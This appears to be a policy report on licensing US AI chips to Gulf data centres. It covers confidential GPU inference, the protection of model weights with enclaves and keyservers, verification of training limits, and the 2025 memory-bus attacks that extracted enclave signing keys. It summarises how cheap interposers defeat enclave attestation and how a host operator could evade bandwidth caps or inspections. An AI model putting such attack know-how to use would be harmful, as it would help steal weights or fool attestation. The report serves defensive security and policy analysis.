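No one has built the full system, and its designers expect that reaching a very high standard of physical security could take several years. They suggest starting with locks, seals, cameras and sensors that make a machine erase its memory when someone opens it. In a G42 building, G42 would control the room where those cameras and sensors operate. Seals might show afterwards that someone had opened a server, but the laboratory could not get its weights back.

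### What an inspector could measure

The table shows what an inspector at a Gulf site could check using each document, and the main thing that the inspector could not.

| Document | What an inspector could check | What would remain unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Whether SL4 measures are in place; whether a hired team can get the weights out | How much physical attack the enclaves can survive |
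| Thiergart and colleagues | Rack shielding of 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz; alarm response times; security features on a sample of chips | How strong the tamper protection is; what output limit is safe |
| NIST draft | Access controls, logs and limits on gateways | The building, its staff and the supply chain |
| *AI Security Priorities* | Nothing directly; better audit protocols rank seventh among its priorities | Everything at the site |
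| *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* | Whether opening a sample unit erases its keys; whether it matches the published design | Everything until someone builds the units |

The chip tests are the most useful part of the SL5 draft for a license. Before accepting accelerators, the buyer tests a sample to see whether the host computer can read protected memory, whether attestation reports pass verification, and whether the chip rejects unsigned firmware. American inspectors could run these tests before the chips leave the United States and repeat them on randomly chosen units in Abu Dhabi.

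Inspectors would also need to return without warning, because the host could attach a device to a server the day after an inspection. Remote attestation, which identifies the chip and its software, continues between visits but may not reveal a probe on the memory wiring. BIS would need the Emirati government's consent for surprise visits and should get it before the chips ship.

None of the documents specifies how much physical attack an enclave must withstand. The SL5 draft requires network encryption devices to meet a federal standard, FIPS 140-3 Level 3, but sets no equivalent for accelerators. The designers of the sealed enclosure say that no existing tamper-protection standard suits AI chips. BIS could commission a test in which a skilled team tries to extract a key, given a fixed budget, several months and a supply of spare chips. To set the budget, it would first have to estimate how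 much the host state would spend on an attack.

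## What confidential inference on GPUs can protect today

BIS can require enclaves in the Gulf only if buyers there can order machines that have them. Nvidia released confidential computing for general use on its H100 GPUs in February 2024 and extended its guidance to the newer Blackwell chips in August 2025, according to the version history of Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). A Blackwell server can now spread a model of several hundred billion parameters over eight GPUs and encrypt the traffic between them. The slowdown can be as small as a few percent. Much less public evidence is available for models too large for one server. The systems that G42 and Humain are buying may also lack part of the protection.

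### What each generation encrypts

A GPU can run in confidential mode only with a server processor that has its own enclave, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, intercepted messages between Nvidia's software and the H100 to work out how the GPU and processor work together. They had to because Nvidia keeps most of the design closed, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how secure the design is.

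The model starts in the protected virtual machine. Nvidia's driver, running inside that machine, sets up session keys with the GPU and encrypts the data it sends, because the host operator can tap PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its GPUs. The GPU decrypts the data and stores them in its high-bandwidth memory.

The weights are in plaintext in the GPU's memory because the GPU reads them constantly. A firewall in the chip keeps the CPU and other devices out of the protected part of that memory. The memory is sealed in the same package as the GPU, so a technician can't clip a probe onto it as he could with an ordinary memory module. Gu and colleagues treat opening the package as outside the threat model, since an attacker would probably destroy the chip. But a host state with thousands of chips could sacrifice some while it practiced.

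Published accounts disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption as an improvement over the H100. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights as plaintext behind access control on both generations, because encryption would slow every read. Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential computing vendor Phala, agree with *CloakLM* in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). They found that arithmetic on a B300, a Blackwell chip, ran at 99.8 percent of its normal speed in confidential mode, but a memory test ran 9 percent slower, so speed alone doesn't show whether the memory is encrypted.

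Nvidia's release notes for single-GPU Blackwell mode mention encrypted traffic to "external video memory". That may refer to cards like the RTX Pro 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the GPU's package. BIS should get a written answer from Nvidia on which GPUs encrypt this traffic, and assume it is plaintext until then.

GPUs in one server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. The H100's original confidential mode gives each protected virtual machine one GPU and blocks NVLink. Nvidia later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which puts eight GPUs and the four switches between them in one virtual machine and attests both the GPUs and the switches. Nvidia removed NVLink encryption from this mode to make it faster. Leaving the links unencrypted is reasonable when the threat is another customer, because no other customer shares the server, but it exposes data to a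 technician who taps the links.

Nvidia supports NVLink encryption among up to eight GPUs in two Blackwell server models, the HGX B200 and HGX B300. It added this support after releasing the chips. On Nvidia's developer forum, a user who had set up an eight-GPU confidential machine reported that NVLink did not show up and was told that support would come in a later release. By mid-2026, two vendors had published measurements of the feature.

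The next generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every connection in the rack, and Nvidia calls it the first trusted execution environment at that scale. Rubin is in production, but there do not yet seem to be independent tests like those on Blackwell.

| Hardware and mode | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU | GPU memory | Largest protected group |
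|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, single-GPU mode | Encrypted | Blocked | Plaintext behind a firewall | 1 GPU |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe | Encrypted | Plaintext | Plaintext behind a firewall | 8 GPUs |
| Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Probably plaintext behind a firewall | 8 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Unclear | 72 GPUs |

This matters for G42 and Humain because Commerce measured their November 2025 approvals in GB300 chips. GB300 systems pair Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's Grace processor, but Nvidia's release notes for Blackwell's confidential mode list host software for Intel and AMD processors. If Rubin is the first rack to protect processors, GPUs and NVLink together, GB300 racks presumably leave at least one of the three unprotected.

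The HGX B300 uses the same generation of GPU with a separate Intel or AMD processor, and Nvidia does list it as supported. A license that required enclaves would therefore have to specify the whole server, not just the GPU. Gulf buyers would need to know this before ordering.

### What it costs in speed

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's own calculations, but it does slow data moving in and out of the GPU. Yin and Wang found that it cut CPU-to-GPU transfer speed from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second for a single program on a B300.

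Small commands cause trouble too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200s for the vendor Confidential.ai. Each time the processor told a GPU to start a piece of work, confidential mode added about 12 microseconds. One popular serving program sent about 185 such commands for every step, in which the model writes one token for each conversation it is handling:

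185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds per step

With eight conversations at once, a step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it, so the GPU produced a third fewer tokens. Serving more conversations at once spreads the delay over more tokens. Software can also bundle the commands, or wait in a separate thread so that the next step can start. Changes like these nearly eliminated the loss on one GPU.

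The losses below come from comparisons of the same hardware with confidential mode on and off.

| Test | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang, May 2026 | One B300 | Gemma-4-26B | 28% |
| Yin and Wang, May 2026 | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 21%, or 9% after changing one setting |
| Yin and Wang, May 2026 | One B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, few requests | 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | 34–39% |
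| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | About 1% in most tests |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Eight B200s | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 11% with short prompts, 2% with long ones |

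Nvidia advertises that confidential inference runs at up to 98 percent of unprotected speed, which fits the best of these results. For the older H100 and H200, Nutanix, another vendor, put the loss of speed at 0 to 7 percent when a large model runs steadily and 45 to 70 percent when the work involves a lot of loading.

All of these companies have something to sell in this market, though the vendors also published losses of more than a third, which are unlikely to help them sell. Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once because they had to return the B300 before they could repeat them. Asad and Grunseid ran their main test five times in each mode, so their figures of 1.5 and 3 percent are the most reliable in the table. Those figures are for long answers, however. When the same model wrote only 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14 percent, because reading the prompt requires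 the most traffic between GPUs and is a larger share of the work when the answer is short.

The best results also depend on software changes that were not yet standard in common serving programs. An operator that turned on confidential computing without these changes could lose a third of its output. An American laboratory should lose much less because it writes or adapts its own serving software. A Gulf buyer could reasonably object to the engineering work and the delay, but a large permanent loss of capacity looks avoidable.

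Restarts add a separate delay. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B into a confidential B300 with the default software and 8.4 seconds with a loader they wrote. Loading time limits how often a laboratory can make servers restart and request the weights key again from the keyserver. At five minutes per restart, a daily check would be tolerable but an hourly one would not.

These benchmarks measure only speed. Asad and Grunseid assume that the protection works and say they did not audit it.

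### Serving a frontier model across many GPUs

Laboratories rarely publish the size of their best models, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic put today's largest at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200:

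8 × 183 gigabytes = 1,464 gigabytes

Such a model would fit in one protected server, with more than 400 gigabytes left for the working data of its conversations. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, but a model of a few trillion parameters might still need more than one server, or a Rubin rack.

Operators may also want several servers for efficiency. Large services often process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, so they must pass each conversation's working data between the groups quickly. A network card can normally copy data directly into a GPU's memory, but confidential mode on Blackwell blocks this. The data must instead go through the processor at each end, crossing the slow encrypted channel between GPU and processor twice.

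Asad and Grunseid describe this as a harder engineering problem and did not measure the overhead. The working data come from users' prompts, so sending that data unencrypted would expose the prompts more than the weights. A new industry standard, TDISP, would let network cards join the protected area, but the hardware and drivers were not yet shipping for the system they tested.

The host operator also keeps some control over the links between GPUs. On a B300 server, Nvidia's Fabric Manager, a program that runs on the host's side, divides the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang ran two protected groups of two GPUs side by side, and each group saw only its own GPUs. A customer can check the attestation of every GPU and whether the links are healthy, but cannot check which version of Fabric Manager set up its group or what routing tables the switches use.

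In Abu Dhabi, G42's staff would run Fabric Manager. Misrouted traffic should arrive as ciphertext, which limits the harm. But the laboratory would rely on NVLink encryption alone, without evidence that the host had set up the switches honestly. Yin and Wang call this a "fabric-attestation gap" and suggest running Fabric Manager in its own protected machine.

Running a model on more servers also gives an attacker more targets. If the model fits in one server, every server that runs it holds a full copy of the weights. A laboratory serving customers from 1,000 servers in Abu Dhabi would send the weights key to 1,000 enclaves, and a thief would have to defeat only one of them.

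### Do enclaves work only for small models?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that governance through enclaves is viable now for smaller models, including distilled ones, which learn to imitate larger models, but that frontier systems must wait until enclaves extend to the GPU. He cites 2025 studies of CPU enclaves. In one, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters produced about 26 tokens a second inside an Intel enclave, and GPUs were on average 12 times as fast as CPUs. A companion study found that data passed between the CPU and GPU unencrypted.

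Those studies describe enclaves without a confidential GPU. Nvidia had been selling confidential GPUs for two years by the time Gomes wrote, and he mentions its technology as one attempt to close the gap. The 2026 measurements show that the technology has closed much of that gap. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen model that Asad and Grunseid ran on eight protected GPUs is more than 250 times the size of the DeepSeek model in Gomes's example.

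His conclusion holds better for older hardware. A Gulf site with H100s could fully protect only models that fit in one GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory, because the eight-GPU mode leaves NVLink unencrypted. On Blackwell, the limit is roughly what one server can hold.

### Anthropic's design, step by step

A protected GPU still needs surrounding software that handles the weights and prompts safely. The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers accelerators with and without their own enclaves. Anthropic's accompanying post from June 2025 describes a design for accelerators without enclaves, because not all AI chips supported confidential computing.

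A small program called the loader runs in its own virtual machine. Once that machine passes the keyserver's check, the loader receives the key, decrypts the weights and sends them only to the accelerator.

Most of the code for running the model sits outside the loader, where engineers can change it often without weakening the protection. This outside code sends programs to the loader as if it were the accelerator. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, and the signature is meant to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed them. So an intruder who took over the outside code could send requests to the model but couldn't run a program that copied the weights.

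A user's prompt arrives encrypted at a separate API server, which decrypts it, turns it into tokens and encrypts it again. The outside code forwards the encrypted tokens to the loader, which decrypts them for the accelerator and encrypts the answer before sending it back the same way.

The prompt is therefore readable in two places, and the post describes the security of only one. An API server in Virginia would take a Saudi hospital's patient records out of the kingdom, which Saudi law restricts, while one in Riyadh would need its own enclave to keep the host operator from reading them.

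The white paper assumes an attacker who controls every machine, network and storage system outside the enclave. It warns of tampering, stolen signing keys and cold boot attacks, in which someone with physical access recovers data left in memory chips after a restart. It recommends patching published flaws quickly and, for models at the highest RAND security level, having a team search for unknown ones.

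Anthropic's post makes a narrower claim, that its design should stop outside hackers and insiders who try to run unreviewed code on the accelerators. But the design leaves physical security and the hypervisor to the compute provider, so it is unsuitable for a site that G42 runs.

A Gulf version would therefore have to use the first approach, with hardware enclaves in both the processor and the GPU. Blackwell servers offer this, but some other chips laboratories use may not. According to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, Google's own AI chips did not support it as of October 2025. A laboratory that relied on those chips at home would have to build and maintain a separate confidential system for its Gulf servers.

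Anthropic also suggested features that would be useful abroad. The loader could refuse to run a request unless a safety classifier, a model that screens for dangerous uses, has signed it. The host operator then couldn't bypass the laboratory's safeguards by sending requests straight to the model.

### OpenAI's 2024 proposal and the services on sale

OpenAI had asked chip makers for much of this in May 2024, when it published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which called for extending trusted computing from the CPU to AI accelerators. Each GPU would have a cryptographic identity and could prove that it was genuine. Labs could then encrypt weights for particular GPUs, and the weights would stay encrypted until they reached one of those GPUs.

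Nvidia's chips now do part of this. Each H100 has an identity key from the factory and can attest to its own state. But in the arrangement Gu and colleagues studied, sensitive code and data pass through the protected virtual machine before reaching the GPU. Someone who breaks the CPU's enclave can therefore get the weights without attacking the GPU. Releasing the key that decrypts the weights directly to the GPU would come closer to OpenAI's request, and would matter most where the host operator can reach the CPU's memory modules.

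Microsoft already sells confidential inference. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), Microsoft's Azure service runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives). Outsiders can check that the service matches the policy, whereas Anthropic's sketch was mainly about which code Anthropic itself would allow near the weights. The Gulf condition needs the kind of check Microsoft offers, but with the laboratory checking a service in a data center that a different company operates.

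The AI developer Cohere sells something similar for its own models. In Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, Intel's attestation service acts as the independent verifier. Nvidia runs a comparable service for its GPUs, so American companies already operate verifiers for both the CPU and the GPU in a protected server. A laboratory could use these services in a Gulf deployment, although it would still want its own keyserver to make the final decision.

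Confidential GPUs are becoming more available. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found confidential H100s in production at only two cloud providers, Microsoft and Google. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including CoreWeave, Lambda and Microsoft. The list, which may be incomplete, does not include G42 or Humain.

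## Keeping frontier training in the United States while allowing inference abroad

A trained model that fits on one server can now run inside protected GPUs with little loss of speed. But training the strongest models takes tens of thousands of GPUs working together, and no current product protects a group that large. One response is for American laboratories to train their best models in the United States and send only finished ones to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, where enclaves would protect the weights while the models answered requests.

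The Biden administration wrote the limit on training abroad into the Diffusion Framework. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the aim as "keeping frontier training at home". The three-part condition would add the provision for inference abroad.

### Why training is harder to protect

A training cluster feeds data through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the weights, then repeats this many thousands of times. Each chip handles a small part of the data or the model, so the chips must combine their results at every step. Blackwell's largest protected group is eight GPUs, so a run on 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 groups. Traffic between groups would have to cross the slow encrypted channel to each server's processor. Rubin's 72-GPU racks would cut that number to about 1,400 groups, but the racks would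 still have to exchange data constantly.

Training also involves more people. Engineers watch a run for weeks or months, replace failed hardware and change the code when something goes wrong. Attestation works best with a program that seldom changes, because the laboratory has to approve each new version before the keyserver will release a key to it. A training cluster also holds things an inference server does not need, such as the training data, unfinished versions of the model, and the laboratory's algorithmic secrets (methods for getting a better model from the same chips).

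The Bureau of Industry and Security gave mixed signals about how much training methods matter. In the Framework, it reasoned that weights are valuable partly because basic model designs and supporting code are often public or easier to reverse engineer. But in the Framework's security annex, it told data centers to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as strictly as the weights.

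If training techniques are worth protecting, keeping training in the United States limits the damage when an enclave abroad fails. A host in Abu Dhabi that extracted a finished model could run it indefinitely, but the model would become outdated, and the host would not have the methods for training its successor. The laboratory could also withhold its newest model until it trusted the site. Weights sent abroad would still need enclaves to protect them.

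### The Diffusion Framework's location limits

The Framework put numbers on the division for companies with universal Validated End User status. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) listed them:

- at least 75 percent of a company's controlled chips had to stay in the United States and the favored destinations
- no more than 7 percent could go to any other single country
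- an American company had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States

BIS measured the shares by computing power and counted everything that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. This made "home" broad enough that an American company could have trained its best model in Japan or Norway.

Under the 7 percent limit, one of the largest companies could have put the equivalent of 350,000 H100s in the UAE if it owned five million, while a company with 100,000 chips could have sent only 7,000. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* objected that such limits amounted to "US government-mandated global compute scarcity".

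A separate paragraph did more to keep training in the United States. Without authorization, validated companies could not train a controlled model (one trained with more than 10^26 operations) "in whole or in part" outside the United States and the favored destinations. They also could not rent out a cluster for such training to a company headquartered elsewhere, so G42 could not have trained a controlled model on Microsoft's chips in Texas. For inference, BIS let validated companies sell access to models or rent out chips to run them, unless Washington imposed the same restrictions on computing inside the United States.

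The 7 percent limit counted only the chips a company owned, which left a gap. A laboratory could have rented a cluster from G42 without using any of its limit, although the chips would have counted toward G42's own. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raised a similar worry about the Emirati campus, where G42 might own the whole cluster and American companies might only have exclusive rights to rent their parts of it.

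### How many chips make a training cluster

In May 2025, Carnegie researchers Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged that exporting tens of thousands of chips over two to three years posed a manageable risk to American control of frontier development. They wrote that exporting more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put a Saudi or Emirati company on track to build frontier-scale data centers. Exporting more than a million to a single company by 2027, as Washington was reportedly considering for G42, could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

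The reported UAE deal allotted 80 percent of 500,000 chips a year to American companies and 20 percent to G42. The table converts these figures to H100-equivalents using Carnegie's estimate that one GB200 matches about 2.5 H100s. It assumes the same ratio for the GB300 and for the chips in the UAE deal.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary licenses for one country through 2027, under the Framework | 50,000, or 100,000 with government assurances |
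| November 2025 approvals, for G42 and Humain each | About 87,500 |
| One company with national status by 2027, under the Framework | 320,000 |
| Carnegie's threshold for a Gulf company | About 400,000 over two years |
| G42's reported 20 percent share | About 250,000 a year |
| American companies' reported 80 percent share | About 1 million a year |

At the reported rate, G42's share alone would pass Carnegie's threshold in about 19 months. Real shipments have been far slower.

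The American share would also have strained the Framework's location limit:

400,000 chips a year ÷ 0.07 ≈ 5.7 million chips

If the American companies owned their chips in the UAE, they would have needed about 5.7 million such chips worldwide for even the first year's shipment to stay within 7 percent of their total.

Giving 80 percent to American companies makes it less likely that an Emirati company trains a frontier model there, but it doesn't settle what happens if the host state takes over the site. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that states could pool chips to build one massive model, though they thought nationalizing and combining separate data centers would be difficult. Putting everything on one campus would make such a takeover easier. Just Security wrote that American officials might fear a single national project absorbing all the chips there.

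Any fixed count also goes out of date. Carnegie noted that xAI planned to put as many as a million GB200s, or about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, at one site in the United States. A count of 400,000 H100-equivalents is 16 percent of that.

A much smaller cluster can train a model above the Framework's 10^26 line. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If software achieves 40 percent of that, a GB300 at the ratio above manages about 10^15:

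10^26 ÷ (35,000 chips × 10^15 per second) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days

The chips that Commerce approved for each Gulf company in November 2025 could train a model using 10^26 operations in about a month, if engineers connected them well and had the data and skill. BIS had set its threshold at that level, which is far below today's frontier.

### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

Reinforcement learning blurs the division between training and inference. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training system adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference, and on long tasks it can take more computing than adjusting the weights. Laboratories have put a growing share of their computing into reinforcement learning since 2024, but they rarely publish figures, so outsiders can't tell how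 much of a frontier model's training now consists of inference.

A laboratory could therefore do part of its training in Abu Dhabi without adjusting any weights there. Protected servers would run the current version of the model and send the attempts to Virginia as text. The laboratory would adjust the weights and send back a new version. For a one-terabyte model and a link of 100 gigabits a second, each transfer would be quick:

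10^12 bytes ÷ 12.5 billion bytes per second = 80 seconds

An attack on the Abu Dhabi enclaves could then expose unreleased models and the tasks the laboratory trains them on. The Framework's ban on training "in part" abroad probably covered this arrangement.

Another, looser provision let validated companies fine-tune a controlled model abroad (adjust it further after its main training) as long as this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with more than 4 × 10^26 operations, that allowance exceeded the 10^26 threshold that made a model controlled. The security annex did not define fine-tuning, so a company could have argued that a large reinforcement learning run qualified.

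A Gulf company may not need American weights. It could start from a strong model with published weights and improve it by reinforcement learning on chips it had bought for inference. The company would then skip pretraining, the stage that most needs a huge, tightly connected cluster.

Long reasoning also weakens the division between domestic training and foreign inference. Newer models can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning often produces a better answer, so the owner of many inference chips can get more out of the same model. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted that even tens of thousands of chips would support nuclear weapons modeling and sophisticated intelligence analysis. Keeping training in the United States does not prevent these uses, although a laboratory that runs the model can still refuse dangerous requests.

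A clearer rule would depend on which model is running. Foreign sites could run only models that the laboratory has already released to customers, while the laboratory would keep every unreleased version in the United States, along with the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning. An auditor could check compliance by comparing the keyserver's records with the laboratory's list of released models, without having to decide whether a particular job counted as training.

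### Finding out what an enclave-protected cluster is doing

For machines that hold American weights, the keyserver already provides a check, since the laboratory can approve only an inference program.

Preventing training on the rest of the cluster is harder, because the same chips can run models and train them. G42 could serve an American model on a tenth of its chips and train its own on the others. If it ran that training in confidential mode, the same protections that hide an American laboratory's model from G42 would hide the training from American inspectors.

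Scher and Thiergart studied how governments could detect a forbidden training run in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. One method is compute accounting. The data center records what every chip does, a verifier confirms as much of the record as possible, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a large run. In the example above, the 10^26 run took 33 days:

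33 days ÷ 365 days ≈ 9 percent

An operator with 35,000 GB300s would therefore have to account for more than 91 percent of its chip-hours in a year to rule out one such run. It would have to account for a larger share if it could combine chips from several sites.

The verifier could confirm parts of the record by repeating samples of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart say such a facility would be hard to set up. Repeating a job also means handing over its inputs, and a Saudi hospital might not agree to send its patients' records. Measuring power use avoids that problem, but G42 would be supplying the measurements of its own work, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work this way when a state is trying to hide it.

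They consider limits on bandwidth especially promising. An inspector would allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a very slow connection to anything outside it. Text can pass through a slow connection, whereas the updates that groups exchange in training cannot. Suppose a group produces 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, and the cap is set at that rate. Sending one update for a one-terabyte model would take:

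10^12 bytes ÷ 400,000 bytes per second = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

A conventional training run needs many thousands of updates. The limit would require only small changes to existing technology. It would work even if every chip ran in confidential mode, because it would not require access to anyone's code.

The host operator could get around the bandwidth cap. Its technicians control the cables and could add faster ones after an inspector leaves, so the cap would need to be backed by cameras or frequent visits. The site also needs an exception for loading new models, and one that allows a terabyte of weights would also allow a training update. Methods that compress updates or send them less often are improving. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of about 5,000 chips could take part in a covert run together. The cap would also do little to stop reinforcement learning, since the model's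 attempts leave each group as text, which takes little bandwidth to send.

Washington could go further and require every chip in the cluster to report its software to an American verifier, which would allow only approved programs. That would close most of these gaps, but an Emirati university would then need American approval to run its own code on chips its country had paid for. The guarantee processor in the FlexHEG design might be less intrusive, because it could compare a chip's memory with the declared job without revealing the job. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips, but no Gulf site is known to use such a processor.

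For now, inspectors can count chips much more reliably than they can tell what the chips are doing. An "inference only" license would be hard to enforce on chips the host owns, so regulators would have to rely mainly on limiting how many it owns.

### Power at home and ambitions in the Gulf

This division also conflicts with the economics of data centers. If American companies can't get enough electricity at home, training is easier to move abroad than inference because it doesn't have to be near users. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted in the Framework that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead.

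Just Security warned that Gulf sites would prolong the shortage at home, because companies that could build in Abu Dhabi would press less for faster permits and more power in the United States. It suggested requiring the big cloud providers to keep a large proportion of their chips in the country, or releasing later Gulf shipments only as American construction kept pace. The administration instead required matching investment from the UAE. Under the licenses that let Nvidia and Cerebras supply it, the country had to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. That investment helps, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the wait for a grid connection.

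Running inference abroad could ease the power shortage by leaving more American electricity for training. The UAE's speed advantage may also be smaller than its reputation suggests, since even before the war, building there saved only about two months on connecting a 100-megawatt site. Losing a training cluster to a missile strike would be worse than losing an inference site, because it could interrupt months of work.

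Gulf governments want more than inference. Lawfare reported that the UAE's AI minister has said he wants the country to supply AI to countries that can't develop their own. According to Just Security, an unnamed American official said the G42 deal could put "the most powerful A.I. training facility in 2029" in the UAE. Abu Dhabi would probably find a training ban harder to accept than an enclave requirement, because a ban restricts what the country does with its own chips. In *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities* (Pasquali 2025), Winter-Levy said that Washington saw its terms as responsible technology development, while others could see them as leverage for extracting geopolitical concessions.

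A narrow ban would hurt the Gulf less. Under the Framework, countries outside the favored group could still develop any model short of the frontier, which would have allowed Arabic-language models and most commercial work. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued that many of the commercial benefits come from building products on cloud services, which doesn't require owning the chips. They also pointed out that many countries lack the talent to train competitive models even with the hardware.

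### What the rules require after July 2026

No published American rule now requires frontier training to stay in the United States. BIS said its July 2026 Federal Register rule allowed license-free chips for approved Emirati entities "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but the rule sets no conditions on training and doesn't require companies to keep any share of their chips in the United States. Microsoft or OpenAI could build its largest training cluster in Abu Dhabi without a chip license. The Emirati government could do the same if it found enough chips and engineers.

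The Framework's limits had bound only companies with validated status, which the approved companies did not need, and BIS rescinded those limits in November 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found that BIS did not complete the required notice to Congress when it decided not to enforce the Framework (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The rescission made this procedural defect irrelevant to training abroad.

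The rules that remain mostly concern who uses the chips. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) confirmed that advanced chips for companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries need a license wherever the chips go. The November rule on remote access targets the same companies. Neither rule prevents an American or Emirati company from training a frontier model in the UAE.

Saudi Arabia is different because Humain still needs a license for each purchase, and the unpublished terms could include a ban on frontier training. The size of each approval is also a limit, and BIS can refuse the next one. BIS's next opportunity with G42 is April 2027, when the company's authorization expires. BIS could then make approval depend on a cap on the chips G42 owns, which officials could check by counting, and let the laboratories use their keyservers to control which models run there.

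## The 2025 memory-bus attacks and what they mean for a foreign host

An American laboratory can control which models run in Abu Dhabi only if the attestation reports that reach its keyserver are true. In the autumn of 2025, two groups of university researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the processors that produce those reports. All three rely on an interposer, a small homemade device that fits between a server's memory module and its slot. The most expensive setup cost less than $1,000.

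The memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its memory, was a known weak point before the 2025 attacks. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) recorded an Intel enclave's traffic on the bus. The processor encrypted the data but not the addresses, so the pattern of memory requests leaked confidential data from a spell checker and a caching program.

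Companies that relied on enclaves often argued that memory-bus attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. Earlier work put the cost at around $170,000, according to *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues bought their own equipment secondhand for less than one percent of that.

### Why encrypted memory gives keys away

A server processor encrypts each block of data with a secret key and the block's address before writing it to memory. The same data at the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext. Someone recording the traffic can notice repeats and work out which ciphertexts stand for which known values.

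This reveals little about model weights, because a block of weights can take far too many values to list. It reveals much more about a program that signs or decrypts data, because that program handles a small set of predictable values in an order that depends on its key. The researchers recovered keys this way. The host operator already has the encrypted weights on its disks, so a key is all it needs.

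Chip makers accepted this weakness to protect more memory. Intel's early enclaves on PCs covered at most 256 megabytes and used stronger encryption, which produces a different ciphertext on every write (Goodin 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*). Servers often have to encrypt terabytes, and the stronger method would slow them badly.

The Battering RAM interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker reach data that an enclave stored there. Intel described the result as arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX, its older type of enclave. If weights passed through the processor's memory, an attack of this kind could expose them without the attacker having to steal a key.

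### The three experiments

| Attack | Team | Processors and memory | Equipment | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Effect on GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon, AMD SEV; DDR4 | Under 50 euros | The server's memory slots | Read and write access to SGX memory; data from protected servers | None reported |
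| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon; DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The server's memory slots | The key that signs SGX attestation reports | None reported |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC | Intel SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Memory slots and control of the operating system | Intel signing keys; private keys from programs in Intel and AMD enclaves | The check passed with no GPU protection running |

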